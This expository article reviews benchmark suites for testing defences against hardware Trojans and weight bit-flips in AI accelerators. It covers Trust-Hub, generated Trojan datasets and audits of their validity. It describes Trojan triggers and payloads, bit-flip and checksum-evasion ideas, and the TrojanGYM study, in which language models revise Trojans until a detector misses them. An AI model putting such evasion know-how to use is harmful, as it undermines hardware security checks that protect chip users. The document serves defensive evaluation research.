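# Benchmark suites for testing defences against hardware Trojans and parameter faults in AI accelerators

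## Accelerators, hardware Trojans, parameter faults and benchmarks

An AI accelerator is a chip, or a block of circuitry inside a larger chip, specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. Its users assume that the circuit does what its designers intended and that the model's stored numbers are still the ones that training produced. Either assumption can fail. A hardware Trojan is malicious circuitry added to a design or a chip, usually dormant until a certain condition arises. A parameter fault is a change, caused by an accident or an attack, in a stored weight, bias or other number of the model.

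Engineers have proposed many defences against both, but it is hard to judge how well they work when each team uses its own test cases. The usual remedy in computing is a benchmark suite, a shared collection of test cases with known answers and a fixed way of scoring.

### From memory to prediction

Inference means running a trained model on a new input. Most of the work is one operation, the multiply-accumulate, repeated an enormous number of times: multiply an input by a weight and add the product to a running total. For output $n$ of a layer the total is

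$$A_n = b_n + \sum_m W_{n,m}\,x_m$$

where the $x_m$ are the inputs, the $W_{n,m}$ are the weights and $b_n$ is the bias, a constant that training sets along with the weights.

Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in service since 2015, is a convenient example because *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes its whole data path. Software on the host computer first writes the model's weights into 8 GiB of DRAM beside the chip. During inference the chip only reads them. The weights arrive in 64 KiB tiles, pass through a short queue and load into a grid of 256 by 256 multiply-accumulate units, one 8-bit weight per unit. The inputs come from a 24 MiB buffer on the chip. 32-bit accumulators collect the sums, an activation unit applies a simple nonlinear function (replacing negative values with zero, for example), and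 the results return to the buffer as inputs to the next layer.

The last layer of a classifier outputs one score per class, called a logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. An upstream error therefore changes the prediction only if it changes which logit is largest. If "stop sign" scores 4.1 and "right of way" scores 3.6, an error that adds 0.6 to the "right of way" score changes the prediction, but the same error would have no effect on the prediction if the gap were 8.

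Other accelerators differ more in size and layout than in principle. *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* (2023) lists the typical parts as off-chip DRAM, a smaller on-chip buffer, and an array of processing elements with tiny local memories. The layers of memory reduce traffic to DRAM. Each multiply-accumulate needs three memory reads and one write, according to *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), and going to DRAM for all of them would use far too much energy.

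Where a number is stored also determines who can tamper with it. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks and defences, separates attackers who can reach only the off-chip memory and its bus from attackers who can interfere with the chip itself. It treats attackers who corrupted the design or its manufacture as a further case. Memory stacked inside the same package as the processor leaves no exposed bus, so some threat models for graphics processors count it as trusted.

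### One weight in eight bits

Training normally uses 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point numbers. Quantisation replaces them with small integers and a shared multiplier, the scale factor. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, write that going from 32 bits to 8 reduces memory by a factor of 4 and the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16. In the simplest signed scheme, the stored integer is the weight divided by the scale factor $s$, rounded, and clipped to the range −128 to 127.

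Take a weight of 0.3712 and a scale factor of 0.01. The division gives 37.12, so memory holds the integer 37, and the accelerator computes as if the weight were 0.37. Signed integers normally use two's complement, in which the highest bit counts negatively:

$$w_{\text{int}} = -128\,b_7 + 64\,b_6 + 32\,b_5 + \dots + 2\,b_1 + b_0$$

| Case | Stored bits | Integer | Weight in use |
|---|---|---|---|
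| No fault | 00100101 | 37 | 0.37 |
| Lowest bit flipped | 00100100 | 36 | 0.36 |
| Highest bit flipped | 10100101 | −91 | −0.91 |

Flipping the lowest bit moves the weight by one step, 0.01, which is twice the largest rounding error. Flipping the highest bit moves the weight by 128 steps and reverses its sign. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) show in *From Arithmetic to Logic* that if every bit of a $B$-bit integer flips independently with probability $p$, the variance of the resulting error in the weight is $p(1-p)(4^B-1)/3$. For eight bits, the factor $(4^B-1)/3$ is 21,845. The highest bit contributes 128², or 16,384, of that total, which is three quarters of the variance.

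The scale factor is also stored in memory. In the common scheme with one scale factor per weight tensor (the array that holds a layer's weights), a fault in the scale factor changes every weight in the layer at once. A test that flips bits only in the integers therefore omits some of the most consequential bits in memory.

Published statements appear to conflict on whether quantisation makes a model more or less fragile. *BitFlipScope* (2025), a study of how to find corrupted weights in a language model, used an 8-bit model because each flip has a larger effect when a weight has fewer bits. Bacellar and colleagues conclude that lower precision makes a model less fragile. Both can be right, because quantisation affects the typical flip and the worst flip differently. In a 32-bit floating-point weight, a flip in any of the 23 fraction bits changes the value by half at most, but a flip in the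 top exponent bit turns 0.37 into roughly 1.3 × 10³⁸. An 8-bit integer has no such bit. A robustness figure therefore means little unless the number format is given.

### What a Trojan consists of

A Trojan usually has a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what it does once active. Attackers choose rare triggers so that ordinary testing will not activate them. If a trigger requires one particular 32-bit value on an internal connection, a million random test values have about a 0.02% chance of including it.

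Lee and colleagues report that most Trojan triggers in accelerators depend on an unusual data value or input image, or on a sequence of them. Others depend on control signals, such as an odd pattern of memory accesses. The *Trojan Taxonomy* from Trust-Hub, a website that distributes a widely used collection of infected circuits, also lists triggers based on elapsed time or physical conditions such as temperature, as well as Trojans that are always on.

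*TrojanLoC* (2025), a paper on locating Trojans in source code, divides payloads into four types: those that change the circuit's function, leak information, deny service or degrade performance. Only some of these affect the model's predictions. A Trojan that leaks weights, for example, can leave every prediction correct, so a test that checks only predictions will miss it.

A chip design goes through several forms before manufacture, and a Trojan appears in different files depending on when it was inserted. Engineers first write the design as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes registers, signals and the logic between them. A synthesis tool turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of gates and their connections. Other tools turn the netlist into a layout, which fixes the position and dimensions of every component and wire. The fabrication plant makes its masks from the layout.

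An attacker can insert a Trojan at any of these points. *TroLL* (2023) names suppliers of third-party circuit blocks, rogue designers, malicious design tools and untrusted fabrication plants as possible sources. A Trojan in the RTL source code carries through to the netlist, the layout and the chip. One added by a synthesis tool is absent from the RTL, so reviewing the RTL cannot reveal it. One added in the layout is also absent from the netlist, and one added by changing the masks is absent from every design file. Trust-Hub also counts Trojans that add no gates and only alter a physical property, such as wire thickness.

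Looking for the last kinds requires examining the chip itself, and the tools for that lag behind manufacturing. According to *TroLL*, as of 2023, 14 nm was the smallest process at which reverse engineers were publicly known to have recovered a whole chip's netlist, and 20 nm was the smallest at which this kind of Trojan search had been demonstrated. Leading chips had already reached 3 nm.

### Accidents, attacks and an overlap

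Radiation, heat and low supply voltage can corrupt memory by accident. A fault model specifies which bits change, when and how. In the simplest model, every bit flips independently with the same small probability. Bacellar and colleagues use this model but note that real memory also has stuck cells, whole-row failures and bursts of neighbouring errors, for which their formulas no longer give exact predictions.

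Deliberate faults need a different model from random ones because the attacker chooses where they occur. In a bit-flip attack, someone inverts selected stored bits, for instance through Rowhammer, which disturbs DRAM cells by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. A natural way to model this is to give the attacker a budget of changes. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) allows an attacker to alter any *m* parameters by at most *n* bits each, and analyses the worst case. Neural networks tolerate a fair amount of random noise, so a network that survives thousands of random flips may still fail after a handful of chosen ones. Inference hardware rarely rewrites its weights, so one undetected flip can affect every later prediction until someone reloads the model.

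A hardware Trojan alters the circuit and may leave the model in memory intact, whereas a parameter fault alters the numbers that a correctly working circuit uses. The two overlap when a Trojan's payload is itself a parameter change. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) built a Trojan that replaces selected weights as they stream into the accelerator. The multiply-accumulate units then work on altered values, but a cryptographic check of the stored model does not detect the change because the copy in memory stays intact. This case is awkward but valuable for a test suite because it belongs in both the Trojan half and the parameter-fault half.

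### Four classes of defence

*Inspection before fabrication* examines the design files. Some methods try to prove that the circuit obeys stated security rules. Others train a classifier on the graph of signals and gates to mark suspicious regions. These methods can catch a Trojan before anyone pays to make the chip, but they scale poorly to large designs and cannot find Trojans inserted later.

*Testing of chips* is done on finished silicon. Functional tests apply inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, but they work poorly against Trojans with rare triggers. Side-channel tests measure power consumption, delay or electromagnetic emission, because a Trojan's extra circuitry leaves some trace even while dormant. Most side-channel tests need a Trojan-free version of the chip, called a golden design, or at least measurements from one. *Software Variants for Hardware Trojan Detection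 and Resilience in COTS Processors* (2021) notes that buyers of off-the-shelf processors have neither. Warnecke and colleagues add that no golden design exists if the designer or a supplier inserted the Trojan.

*Detection during operation* checks for parameter faults and Trojans while the model runs. Against parameter faults, the system can store the sum of each row of weights as a checksum and compare it on loading. This adds little overhead, but an attacker can evade it by flipping several bits in a way that leaves the sum unchanged. Cryptographic hashes close that gap but require more computation and memory traffic. Against Trojans, a spare processing element can repeat the work of its neighbours in turn and raise an alarm when the results differ. Rahaman, Paria and colleagues, in *Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses*, favour performance counters, which record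 how a neural workload executes, as a low-overhead source of warnings on small devices.

*Tolerance or recovery* aims to keep the system useful after something has gone wrong. The oldest example is error-correcting memory, which usually corrects any single flipped bit in a word and detects two. *BitFlipScope* addresses larger damage by locating the corrupted part of a language model so that its operator can repair it. Redundant hardware from different vendors can keep a system working despite a Trojan, assuming that the vendors' parts do not all carry the same one.

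A fair number of methods fit none of these classes because they try to prevent Trojans from being inserted. The comparison in *HOACS* (2024) puts prevention in its own category, which includes logic encryption (hiding a circuit's function behind a key) and split manufacturing. A collection of already infected circuits is of little use for evaluating prevention methods.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

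Detection defences need a common arithmetic. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 designs, of which 20 contain a Trojan, with the following invented results:

| | Detector raises an alarm | Detector raises no alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 18 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Clean | 49 (false positives) | 931 (true negatives) | 980 |

The true-positive rate is the share of infected designs that the detector catches: 18 of 20, or 90%. Recall is another name for the same figure. The false-positive rate is the share of clean designs that raise an alarm, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 18 of 67, or about 27%. The F1 score combines precision and recall in a single number, their harmonic mean:

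$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \approx 41\%$$

If the same detector is tested on 500 infected and 500 clean designs, and still catches 90% of the infected ones and raises false alarms on 5% of the clean ones, its precision rises to about 95% and its F1 to about 92%, only because the mix of designs has changed. F1 scores from papers that use different mixes are therefore not comparable, even if the papers use the same formula. Plain accuracy is an even worse measure, because in the original example the detector is right on 94.9% of designs, while one that never raises an alarm is right on 98%.

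The unit counted also matters. A detector may label whole designs, modules of source code or single gates. Because a Trojan usually makes up a tiny part of its host, the counts of Trojan and clean items are far more lopsided for gates than for whole designs. For parameter faults, the natural units are injected faults and fault-free runs. A recovery method needs further measures, such as the model's accuracy after repair.

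### What a benchmark adds to a paper's own test

A team that designs both a detector and its test can easily, without meaning to, choose Trojans of the kind the detector finds. With shared test cases, teams no longer choose their own Trojans. Scoring also requires known answers. Whoever inserted a Trojan can identify its gates, and clean designs in the same set reveal false alarms. A shared scoring method fixes the unit of counting, the mix of cases and the formula before anyone sees a result.

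In 2003, the software researcher Susan Elliott Sim, with Steve Easterbrook and Richard Holt, developed a theory of benchmarking by studying successful benchmarks such as SPEC CPU2000, a set of programs for comparing processors. They found that these benchmarks had a comparison that people care about, a sample of tasks and a measure of performance. Lutz Prechelt's lecture slides on their theory describe that measure as one of fitness for purpose. This is a stricter demand than it may seem, because a detector can do very well on circuits unlike any that manufacturers make.

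*Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, 2025) found no standard platform for assessing the security of AI accelerators, and called for common benchmarks and metrics that would allow fair comparison. Existing Trojan benchmarks are part of the difficulty. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) observe that public benchmarks are hand-made and much smaller than industrial chips, which often contain hundreds of thousands to millions of internal connections. Because they consider it risky to release truly malicious RTL, their method inserts Trojan-like structures into large netlists without changing what the circuit does for its user.

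## Published collections of Trojan-infected circuits

Researchers who need an infected circuit often get one from Trust-Hub. Each entry in its collection, called a "trust benchmark", is an ordinary circuit with a Trojan added at a documented place. *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits* (Shakya, He and colleagues, 2017) presents the collection as a replacement for the Trojans that earlier researchers made for their own papers. Those researchers also used different measures of success and assumed different amounts of manufacturing variation between chips.

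### Six headings, some of them half empty

Trust-Hub sorts its Trojans under six headings. The insertion phase is the stage of production at which the attacker struck. The abstraction level is the form of the design that the attacker changed, such as RTL or layout. Activation and effect correspond to the trigger and the payload, and location is the affected part of the chip. Physical characteristics cover the Trojan's size, how widely its gates spread across the layout, and whether it adds gates or only alters existing wires. Shakya and colleagues counted the entries in each category as of 2017:

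| Heading | Categories with entries | Categories without any |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion phase | Design 80, fabrication 8 | Specification, testing, assembly and packaging |
| Abstraction level | RTL 51, gate 25, layout 12 | System, development environment, physical |
| Activation | Triggered 79, always on 11 | None |
| Effect | Change function 35, deny service 34, leak information 24, degrade performance 3 | None |
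| Location | Processor 51, input/output 4, power supply 2, clock grid 2 | Memory |
| Physical characteristics | Type 86, structure 8, distribution 2 | Size |

The counts don't all sum to the same total. Some entries fall into several categories, many have no location, and the counts by abstraction level sum to 88, although the paper elsewhere gives a total of 91.

The 2017 collection had no memory Trojans, which Trust-Hub defines as Trojans that change stored values or block reads and writes. This is the most important gap for work on neural networks, because an attacker could use one to corrupt a model's weights.

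The hosts are mostly small and general, including circuits for AES and RSA encryption, two simple microcontrollers, a serial port, an Ethernet controller, a display controller and several circuits from older benchmark sets. *A Benchmark Suite of RT-level Hardware Trojans for Pipelined Microprocessor Cores* (Damljanovic, Ruospo and colleagues, 2021) counted 52 RTL entries on only eight hosts, and 21 of those entries were in AES circuits. A detector's average score over the 52 entries therefore depends heavily on its score on AES.

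### Contents of an entry

An entry's name identifies the host circuit, the Trojan, its placement and its version. For example, MC8051-T1000 is Trojan number 10 in the 8051 microcontroller, placement 0, version 0. The numbering restarts for every host, so Trojan 10 in one circuit may be unrelated to Trojan 10 in another.

Besides the infected design, an entry includes documentation of the Trojan's size, trigger and effect. For RS232-T1200, a Trojan in a serial port, Shakya and colleagues give an activation probability of 8.47 × 10⁻¹¹ and name the output that the Trojan takes over. Most entries also come with two testbenches, programs that feed inputs to a simulated circuit. One is for the clean version, and the other activates the Trojan so that a user can confirm it has an effect.

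Only some entries include a clean counterpart, and missing files limit which defences an entry can test. EthernetMAC10GE-T200 has an infected layout and a clean netlist, but no RTL and no clean layout. Shakya and colleagues distinguish seven attack models, according to which of three parties are untrustworthy: the supplier of circuit blocks, the chip's developer and the fabrication plant. This entry fits none of the seven as it stands. It could serve for three with extra work, but not for the other four, because it has no RTL.

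The documentation also identifies the lines of code or gates that contain the Trojan, so a team that reads it before testing can tune its detector to those Trojans. Shakya and colleagues ask users to consult it only after testing, but nothing enforces the request. Later audits found defects in some entries.

### Choosing where a Trojan goes

A Trojan that ordinary production tests would find makes a poor test case, so Shakya and colleagues searched each host circuit for places that those tests cover poorly.

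For RTL they defined a quantity called statement hardness, which measures how rarely a line of code runs. Suppose a control signal can take any value from $L_0$ to $U_0$, and a statement runs only when the value lies between $L$ and $U$. Then

$$\text{hardness} = \frac{U_0 - L_0 + 1}{U - L + 1}$$

A statement that runs for only one value of a 6-bit signal has a hardness of 64. Observability measures how easily a signal's value reaches an output of the circuit. In b01, a small circuit from a 1999 benchmark set, the greatest hardness was 64 and the greatest observability was 0.5. In the larger b05, hardness reached 440,000 and observability was 0, so a functional test could easily miss a change there.

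The gate-level search combines three analyses. A power analysis estimates how often each connection, or net, switches between 0 and 1. A delay analysis identifies nets on paths with time to spare, where a little more load would not slow the chip. A structural analysis identifies nets that standard fault tests cannot check. Shakya and colleagues ran all three on an Ethernet controller with 102,669 nets. Of these, 7,003 had a switching probability below 0.01 and 99 had one below 0.0001. The structural analysis found no untestable faults. After the team excluded nets that share a path, 494 remained as candidate connections for a Trojan.

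For layouts, the team mapped the empty space where extra gates would fit and compared it with the positions of rarely switching, non-critical nets. At every level, people then inserted the Trojans by hand. Finally, the team ran production-style tests on the infected circuits. In one test, the Ethernet controller received 5,218 random input vectors while containing a 12-gate Trojan. The host circuit switched about 107 million times and the Trojan's gates 4,229 times, but the payload never activated.

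The power analysis assumes that every primary input and memory output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. This is a reasonable default for a circuit with no known workload, but it describes a neural network poorly. An activation function that replaces negative values with zero produces long runs of zeros, so some nets expected to switch often would rarely switch in use, and a trigger expected to be rare could be common.

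### A score for side-channel visibility

To compare gate-level Trojans, Shakya and colleagues defined a detectability score with one component for power and one for delay:

$$T = \sqrt{\left(\frac{A_T/S_T}{A_F/S_F}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{C_T}{C_F}\right)^2}$$

$A_T$ is the number of transitions (switches between 0 and 1) inside the Trojan, and $S_T$ is its size in gates. $A_F$ and $S_F$ are the same quantities for the clean host under the same inputs. $C_T$ is the capacitance the Trojan adds, which slows signals down, and $C_F$ is the capacitance of the most heavily loaded path that the Trojan affects. A higher score means the Trojan is easier to detect.

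The team placed the same 12-gate Trojan at four locations in the Ethernet controller:

| Location | Transitions in the Trojan | Power component | Delay component | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,682 | 0.852 | 0.007 | 0.852 |
| 2 | 4,229 | 0.337 | 0.069 | 0.344 |
| 3 | 3,598 | 0.287 | 0.101 | 0.304 |
| 4 | 13,484 | 1.075 | 0.094 | 1.079 |

The same Trojan's score varies by a factor of 3.5, so a benchmark that records only a Trojan's design leaves out much of what makes it hard to find. Among the other entries the team scored, the lowest value was 0.014, for a Trojan in the circuit s38584. None of that Trojan's gates switched during the test. A 731-gate Trojan in the same circuit scored 2.85 because it added so much capacitance.

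The score divides a Trojan's activity by its size, so a Trojan with twice the gates and twice the switching gets the same power component, although a power meter would register twice the extra activity. Even at location 4, the easiest of the four, the Trojan accounts for only about 0.013% of all switching. The score also does not apply to detectors that analyse source code or circuit graphs, which use neither power nor delay.

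### Networks, processors and circuit boards

Later suites covered host circuits that were neglected in Trust-Hub. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark Suite of Hardware Trojans for On-Chip Networks*, infected several versions of the network that carries data between the cores of a many-core chip. They measured how much area and power each Trojan added and how it affected the network's performance, and used functional tests and side-channel analysis to check how hard it was to detect. The performance measurements describe a payload by the harm it does to the whole system, whereas Trust-Hub mostly documents the signal that the payload changes.

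Damljanovic and colleagues chose a processor as the host circuit because Trust-Hub's RTL processors were old and simple, and none had a pipeline like those in current embedded chips. They used mor1kx, an open-source core with a four-stage pipeline. They designed eight Trojans for different parts of it, including the caches and the interrupt controller, and derived 20 variants by changing the triggers, for a total of 28. Some variants keep the trigger condition and only spread its code over more processes, to test whether a detector has learned a coding style.

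The eight original Trojans added less than 0.1% to the core's area and less than 0.08% to its power, and left its slowest path unchanged. One trigger activates after ten particular instructions in a row. Ten instructions chosen at random from the 96 available would match with a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁰.

The suite's labels are less reliable than its measurements. The overview lists one Trojan as degrading performance, but in the detailed description it stalls the processor indefinitely. Another is listed as causing denial of service but described as causing only a slowdown. A detector that correctly predicts the type of either Trojan could therefore be marked wrong. Damljanovic and colleagues announced that they would put the suite on Trust-Hub.

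Circuit boards need a different taxonomy because an attacker can still solder parts onto a finished board. Hoque, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *An Automated Framework for Board-level Trojan Benchmarking*, built Trojans from ordinary components such as resistors and transistors, which attract no attention on a board already full of them. Their tool combined five triggers with three payloads and inserted each of the 15 combinations into ten open-source boards, producing 150 infected designs. It then checked that each Trojan was connected and that the board broke no manufacturing rules, but these checks do not show that the trigger can fire.

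Hoque and colleagues manufactured a board with five Trojans and compared the current it drew when each Trojan was idle and when it was switching. The largest increase was 3.5%. They argue that an increase this small would not raise suspicion without a clean board for reference. The comparison also suggests that a defender with a clean board would have a difference to measure, at least while the Trojan was active.

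### Collections of bugs and of rules

Two projects from 2024 addressed many kinds of hardware flaw, including Trojans. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has run a public collection of flawed software for almost 20 years, proposed a hardware equivalent called the Secure Hardware Assurance Reference Dataset. *Report on Secure Hardware Assurance Reference Dataset (SHARD) Program* (Black and Okun, 2024) describes what NIST achieved with an initial $50,000. Black and Okun decided to accept digital designs of any size in the three main hardware languages, and favoured labelling each flaw with its type and line number.

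The project team also found thousands of candidate designs online. Few had known bugs, because the people who run the sites want the designs to be correct, so somebody would have to insert the errors. As of October 2024, the team had produced a plan and an annotated reading list, but no dataset. They still planned to collect and label the designs and build the searchable database.

*Security Properties for Open-Source Hardware Designs* (Rogers, Shakeel and colleagues, 2024) provides security properties, which most collections of flawed circuits lack. A property is a formal rule that the circuit must never break, for example that nobody can write through the debug port without a password. Many verification tools need both a design and a property, and they search for a sequence of events that breaks the rule. Trust-Hub has a database of such properties, but most of its entries cover small components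 with one to five properties each. Its separate list of six vulnerabilities in a RISC-V processor omits the processor's version.

Rogers and colleagues link to a repository with properties for four flawed designs and a fixed copy of each. Three of the designs come from hardware-hacking contests.

| Design | Known bugs | Published properties |
|---|---|---|
| OR1200 processor | 31 | 71 |
| PULPissimo, 2018 contest | 31 | 20 |
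| OpenPiton, 2019 contest | 66 | 11 |
| OpenPiton, 2021 contest | 99 | 20 |

The properties detect every known bug in the OR1200, but their coverage of the two OpenPiton designs is limited. Rogers and colleagues explain that a plain-English bug description often doesn't identify the signals at fault, and that a property written for the 2019 design may not work on the 2021 version.

An earlier study, HardFails, had used a commercial verification tool on the 2018 contest design. Rogers and colleagues used the same tool on the same design but wrote their own properties. By their tally, they found 19 of the 31 bugs and HardFails had found 15, including one that they missed. The difference is probably due to the properties. If two teams write their own properties, a comparison of their tools is partly a comparison of their skill at writing properties.

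These bugs are only a partial substitute for Trojans. Many are mistakes, such as a missing check, that do not depend on a rare trigger, so a tool that finds them all might still miss a Trojan designed to stay hidden.

### Generated Trojans

People who build detectors eventually become familiar with any fixed collection of test cases. *An Automated Configurable Trojan Insertion Framework for Dynamic Trust Benchmarks* (Cruz, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proposed a tool that generates new cases on demand. The user supplies a netlist and chooses the type of Trojan, the number of trigger signals, the activation probability and the payload. The tool then inserts one or more matching Trojans and ensures they are valid. A state-of-the-art detection technique performed poorly on the resulting circuits. Cruz and colleagues put the tool on Trust-Hub, so others can generate test cases that detector designers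 haven't seen.

*The Seeker's Dilemma* (2024) also disguises the host circuit. It provides a mix of clean and infected circuits, all restructured without changing their function, so a detector cannot find a Trojan just by comparing a circuit with the published original.

Language models then made it possible to generate infected source code in bulk. The dataset TrojanInS, which accompanies *TrojanLoC*, starts from about 4,000 working designs in Verilog, a common language for RTL, taken from public code and teaching material. The team had GPT-4.1 produce four infected versions of each design, one for each of the four payload types. The paper gives the number of infected designs as more than 16,000 in some places and more than 17,000 in others. Its total of 22,065 modules, a fifth of them clean, implies about 17,650.

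Each sample contains the clean file, the infected file, a description of the Trojan and a label for every line. The line labels improve on Trust-Hub's documentation because researchers can use them to test whether a detector locates the malicious code or only guesses that it is present. The paper gives no download address for the dataset.

Detectors that work on circuit graphs did badly on TrojanInS. GNN4TJ, which applies a neural network to a graph of how data flows through the source code, could not process 14% of the designs and was right on 27% of the rest. TrojanSAINT, which works on netlists, failed on the 21% of designs that could not be synthesised and was right on 80% of the rest. A program that always raised an alarm would do as well, because about 80% of the dataset is infected. GPT-4o, simply asked whether a module contained a Trojan, reached 94%. *TrojanLoC*'s detector, trained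 on the dataset, reached 97% to 99%.

The highest figures may overstate how well the detectors find Trojans. GPT-4.1 wrote or edited every infected design, while people wrote most of the clean ones, so a detector could score well by recognising the model's style. The team removed comments and variable names that gave the Trojans away, but other coding habits remain. Related modules may also appear in both the training set, which has 17,658 modules, and the test set, which has 4,407. Neither number is divisible by five, so if each original yields exactly five modules and the team discarded none, at least one original has versions in both sets. The modules are also short, averaging about 112 lines.

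### A language model against a detector

TrojanInS is a large but fixed collection. *TrojanGYM* (Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to revise Trojans in response to a detector. The model inserts a Trojan into a design, and software checks that the result compiles and still passes the normal tests before the detector examines it. If the detector raises an alarm, the model receives the detector's confidence scores and tries again, with a limit of four attempts. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence under test.

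The team first had to repair the detector, GNN4TJ. The original version detected none of 14 Trojans from GHOST, an earlier generator that also uses language models, and in five cases it ran for more than four hours without producing a result. The team wrote a faster parser and trained four models, each for one type of Trojan, on 884 clean designs and 3,536 infected ones. The new version flags a design if any of the four models does, and it caught 7 of the 14 Trojans. The paper's headline improvement from 0% to 60% excludes one type of Trojan and corresponds to 6 of 10. GHOST also produced the Trojans used for training, which probably helped.

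The adaptive test covered four language models, four host designs and four types of Trojan, or 64 cases. On the first attempt, 12.5% of the cases evaded the detector, and by the fourth this had risen to 36%. The evasion rate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 12.5% to 68.75%, while the rates for GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and LLaMA 3.3 70B each ended at 25%.

Sreekumar and colleagues present the other 64% of cases as the detection rate. This is too generous to the detector, because it includes designs that never worked. Their case-by-case results can be tallied as follows:

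| Language model | Evaded the detector | Detected | Failed to compile or failed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| All | 23 | 14 | 27 |

The detector caught 14 of the 37 cases that produced a working design (38%), but only 1 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.5. The other three models had low evasion rates in large part because they had trouble writing working Verilog, which is a poor basis for defence.

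The largest host, a RISC-V processor, appears to be an exception, since only 2 of its 16 cases evaded detection. Trojans may be easier to detect there, but it is equally possible that the detector raises an alarm on that processor whether or not it is infected. The paper reports no false-alarm rate that would distinguish between these explanations. Because any of the detector's four models can trigger an alarm, it will tend to produce more false alarms than a single model would.

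The experiment shows how much a fixed test can overstate a defence's effectiveness. On the same hosts, the same detector missed almost three times as many Trojans once the attacker could see its scores. The team has released its code, so others can repeat the test with a different detector or a stronger language model.

### Where labelled circuits stop helping

Missing a Trojan in a labelled circuit is strong evidence against a detector, provided that the label is right. Finding one is weaker evidence in the detector's favour, because it shows only that the detector can find similar Trojans in similar host circuits, and real attackers have not published their Trojans for comparison. The proportion of infected designs is also artificial. It is four in five in TrojanInS, which inflates any detector's precision.

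The larger problem for AI accelerators is the choice of host circuits. Trust-Hub's 2017 list includes no AI accelerators, and neither do the processor and board suites or TrojanGYM's four designs. The thousands of designs behind TrojanInS may include a few small neural-network blocks, but the designs average 112 lines, which is too short for a whole accelerator.

The lack of accelerators in these collections matters because accelerators have an unusual structure. The first TPU repeats one multiply-accumulate unit 65,536 times. A Trojan in a single unit might be easier to detect than one in a microcontroller, because it could be compared with identical neighbours. That comparison would not be possible for a Trojan in the control logic or the path from memory. A buyer cannot determine from existing scores which effect dominates.

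The payload labels are also too coarse for neural networks. "Changes functionality" adequately describes a Trojan's effect on a cipher, where one wrong bit spoils the output. In a classifier, the same label covers both errors that leave every prediction intact and errors that turn one class into another. Trust-Hub's testbenches can show that a Trojan has taken over a signal, but they don't run a neural network on the infected circuit, so they don't measure the harm to the network's predictions.

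## Audits that tested the Trojan collections

Missing a Trojan counts as a detector's failure only if the circuit contains a working one. Two audits checked whether Trust-Hub's entries contain working Trojans by reading their files, synthesising them and simulating them. Slayback's *A Computer Scientist’s Evaluation of Publically Available Hardware Trojan Benchmarks* (2015) examined 46 of the 92 entries then available. Krieg's *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB* (2023) reviewed 83 of a later total of 106 and judged only three to be effective Trojans.

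### Four properties and one rule

Krieg assumes an attacker who supplies a compromised circuit block as a drop-in replacement for a genuine one. The customer connects it according to the original data sheet and changes nothing else. The attacker is a skilled engineer who expects code reviews and wants to be able to activate the Trojan at will. From this scenario, Krieg derives four properties that every entry needs. The last column below tallies the verdicts he lists.

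| Property | Requirement | Entries without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The host circuit and the Trojan behave as specified, and the code follows good design practice | 74 |
| Stealthiness | The Trojan adds no visible files, modules or ports, imitates the host's coding style and is very unlikely to activate by accident | 48 |
| Persistence | The malicious logic survives synthesis and routine optimisation | 36 |
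| Maliciousness | The Trojan harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the attacker can activate it | 7 |

An entry is effective only if it has all four:

$$E = C \land M \land S \land P$$

Each letter is either true or false, and ∧ means "and", so a single failure disqualifies an entry. The list has 82 verdicts, one fewer than the paper's text gives, a discrepancy too small to matter. Krieg left out eight entries whose Trojans alter only physical characteristics, because those entries come without clean versions. He also skipped some netlists with Trojans similar to those he covered, and two automatically generated entries whose host circuits have no documented function.

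The three entries that passed are Trojans in an RSA encryption circuit (basicRSA-T100), a memory controller (memctrl-T100) and an on-chip interconnect (wb_conmax-T300). When the RSA circuit receives one particular input, the Trojan makes it output its exponent, which may be the private key, instead of the normal result. Slayback's schematic shows the whole RSA Trojan as just two components.

### A trigger that works only before synthesis

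Krieg's worked example is AES-T800, an encryption circuit. According to its documentation, the Trojan is triggered by a predefined sequence of plaintexts, then leaks the secret key through a covert channel.

He first compared the files. The clean version has six and the infected version has ten, with five added and one removed. The infected design also wraps the original top-level module in a new one that has an extra input and an extra output. A customer who expected a drop-in replacement could notice any of these changes. Leaving the extra output unconnected might also disable the Trojan by accident, since a synthesis tool can remove logic whose output is unused.

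Krieg then simulated the source code with the supplied testbench. The trigger signal rose from 0 to 1 after the right sequence of four plaintexts, as documented. When he synthesised the design and ran the simulation again, the trigger signal rose as soon as the circuit came out of reset, without the sequence.

The fault lies in how the trigger records which plaintexts it has received. A digital design normally stores such information in flip-flops, which change only at a clock edge. The trigger code in AES-T800 doesn't use the clock and leaves the stored bits undefined for some combinations of inputs, so the Verilog synthesis standard requires a tool to create latches. A latch can change at any time while its enabling signal is on, which makes its behaviour harder to predict. Engineers also routinely search for unintended latches, so the Trojan is easier to find.

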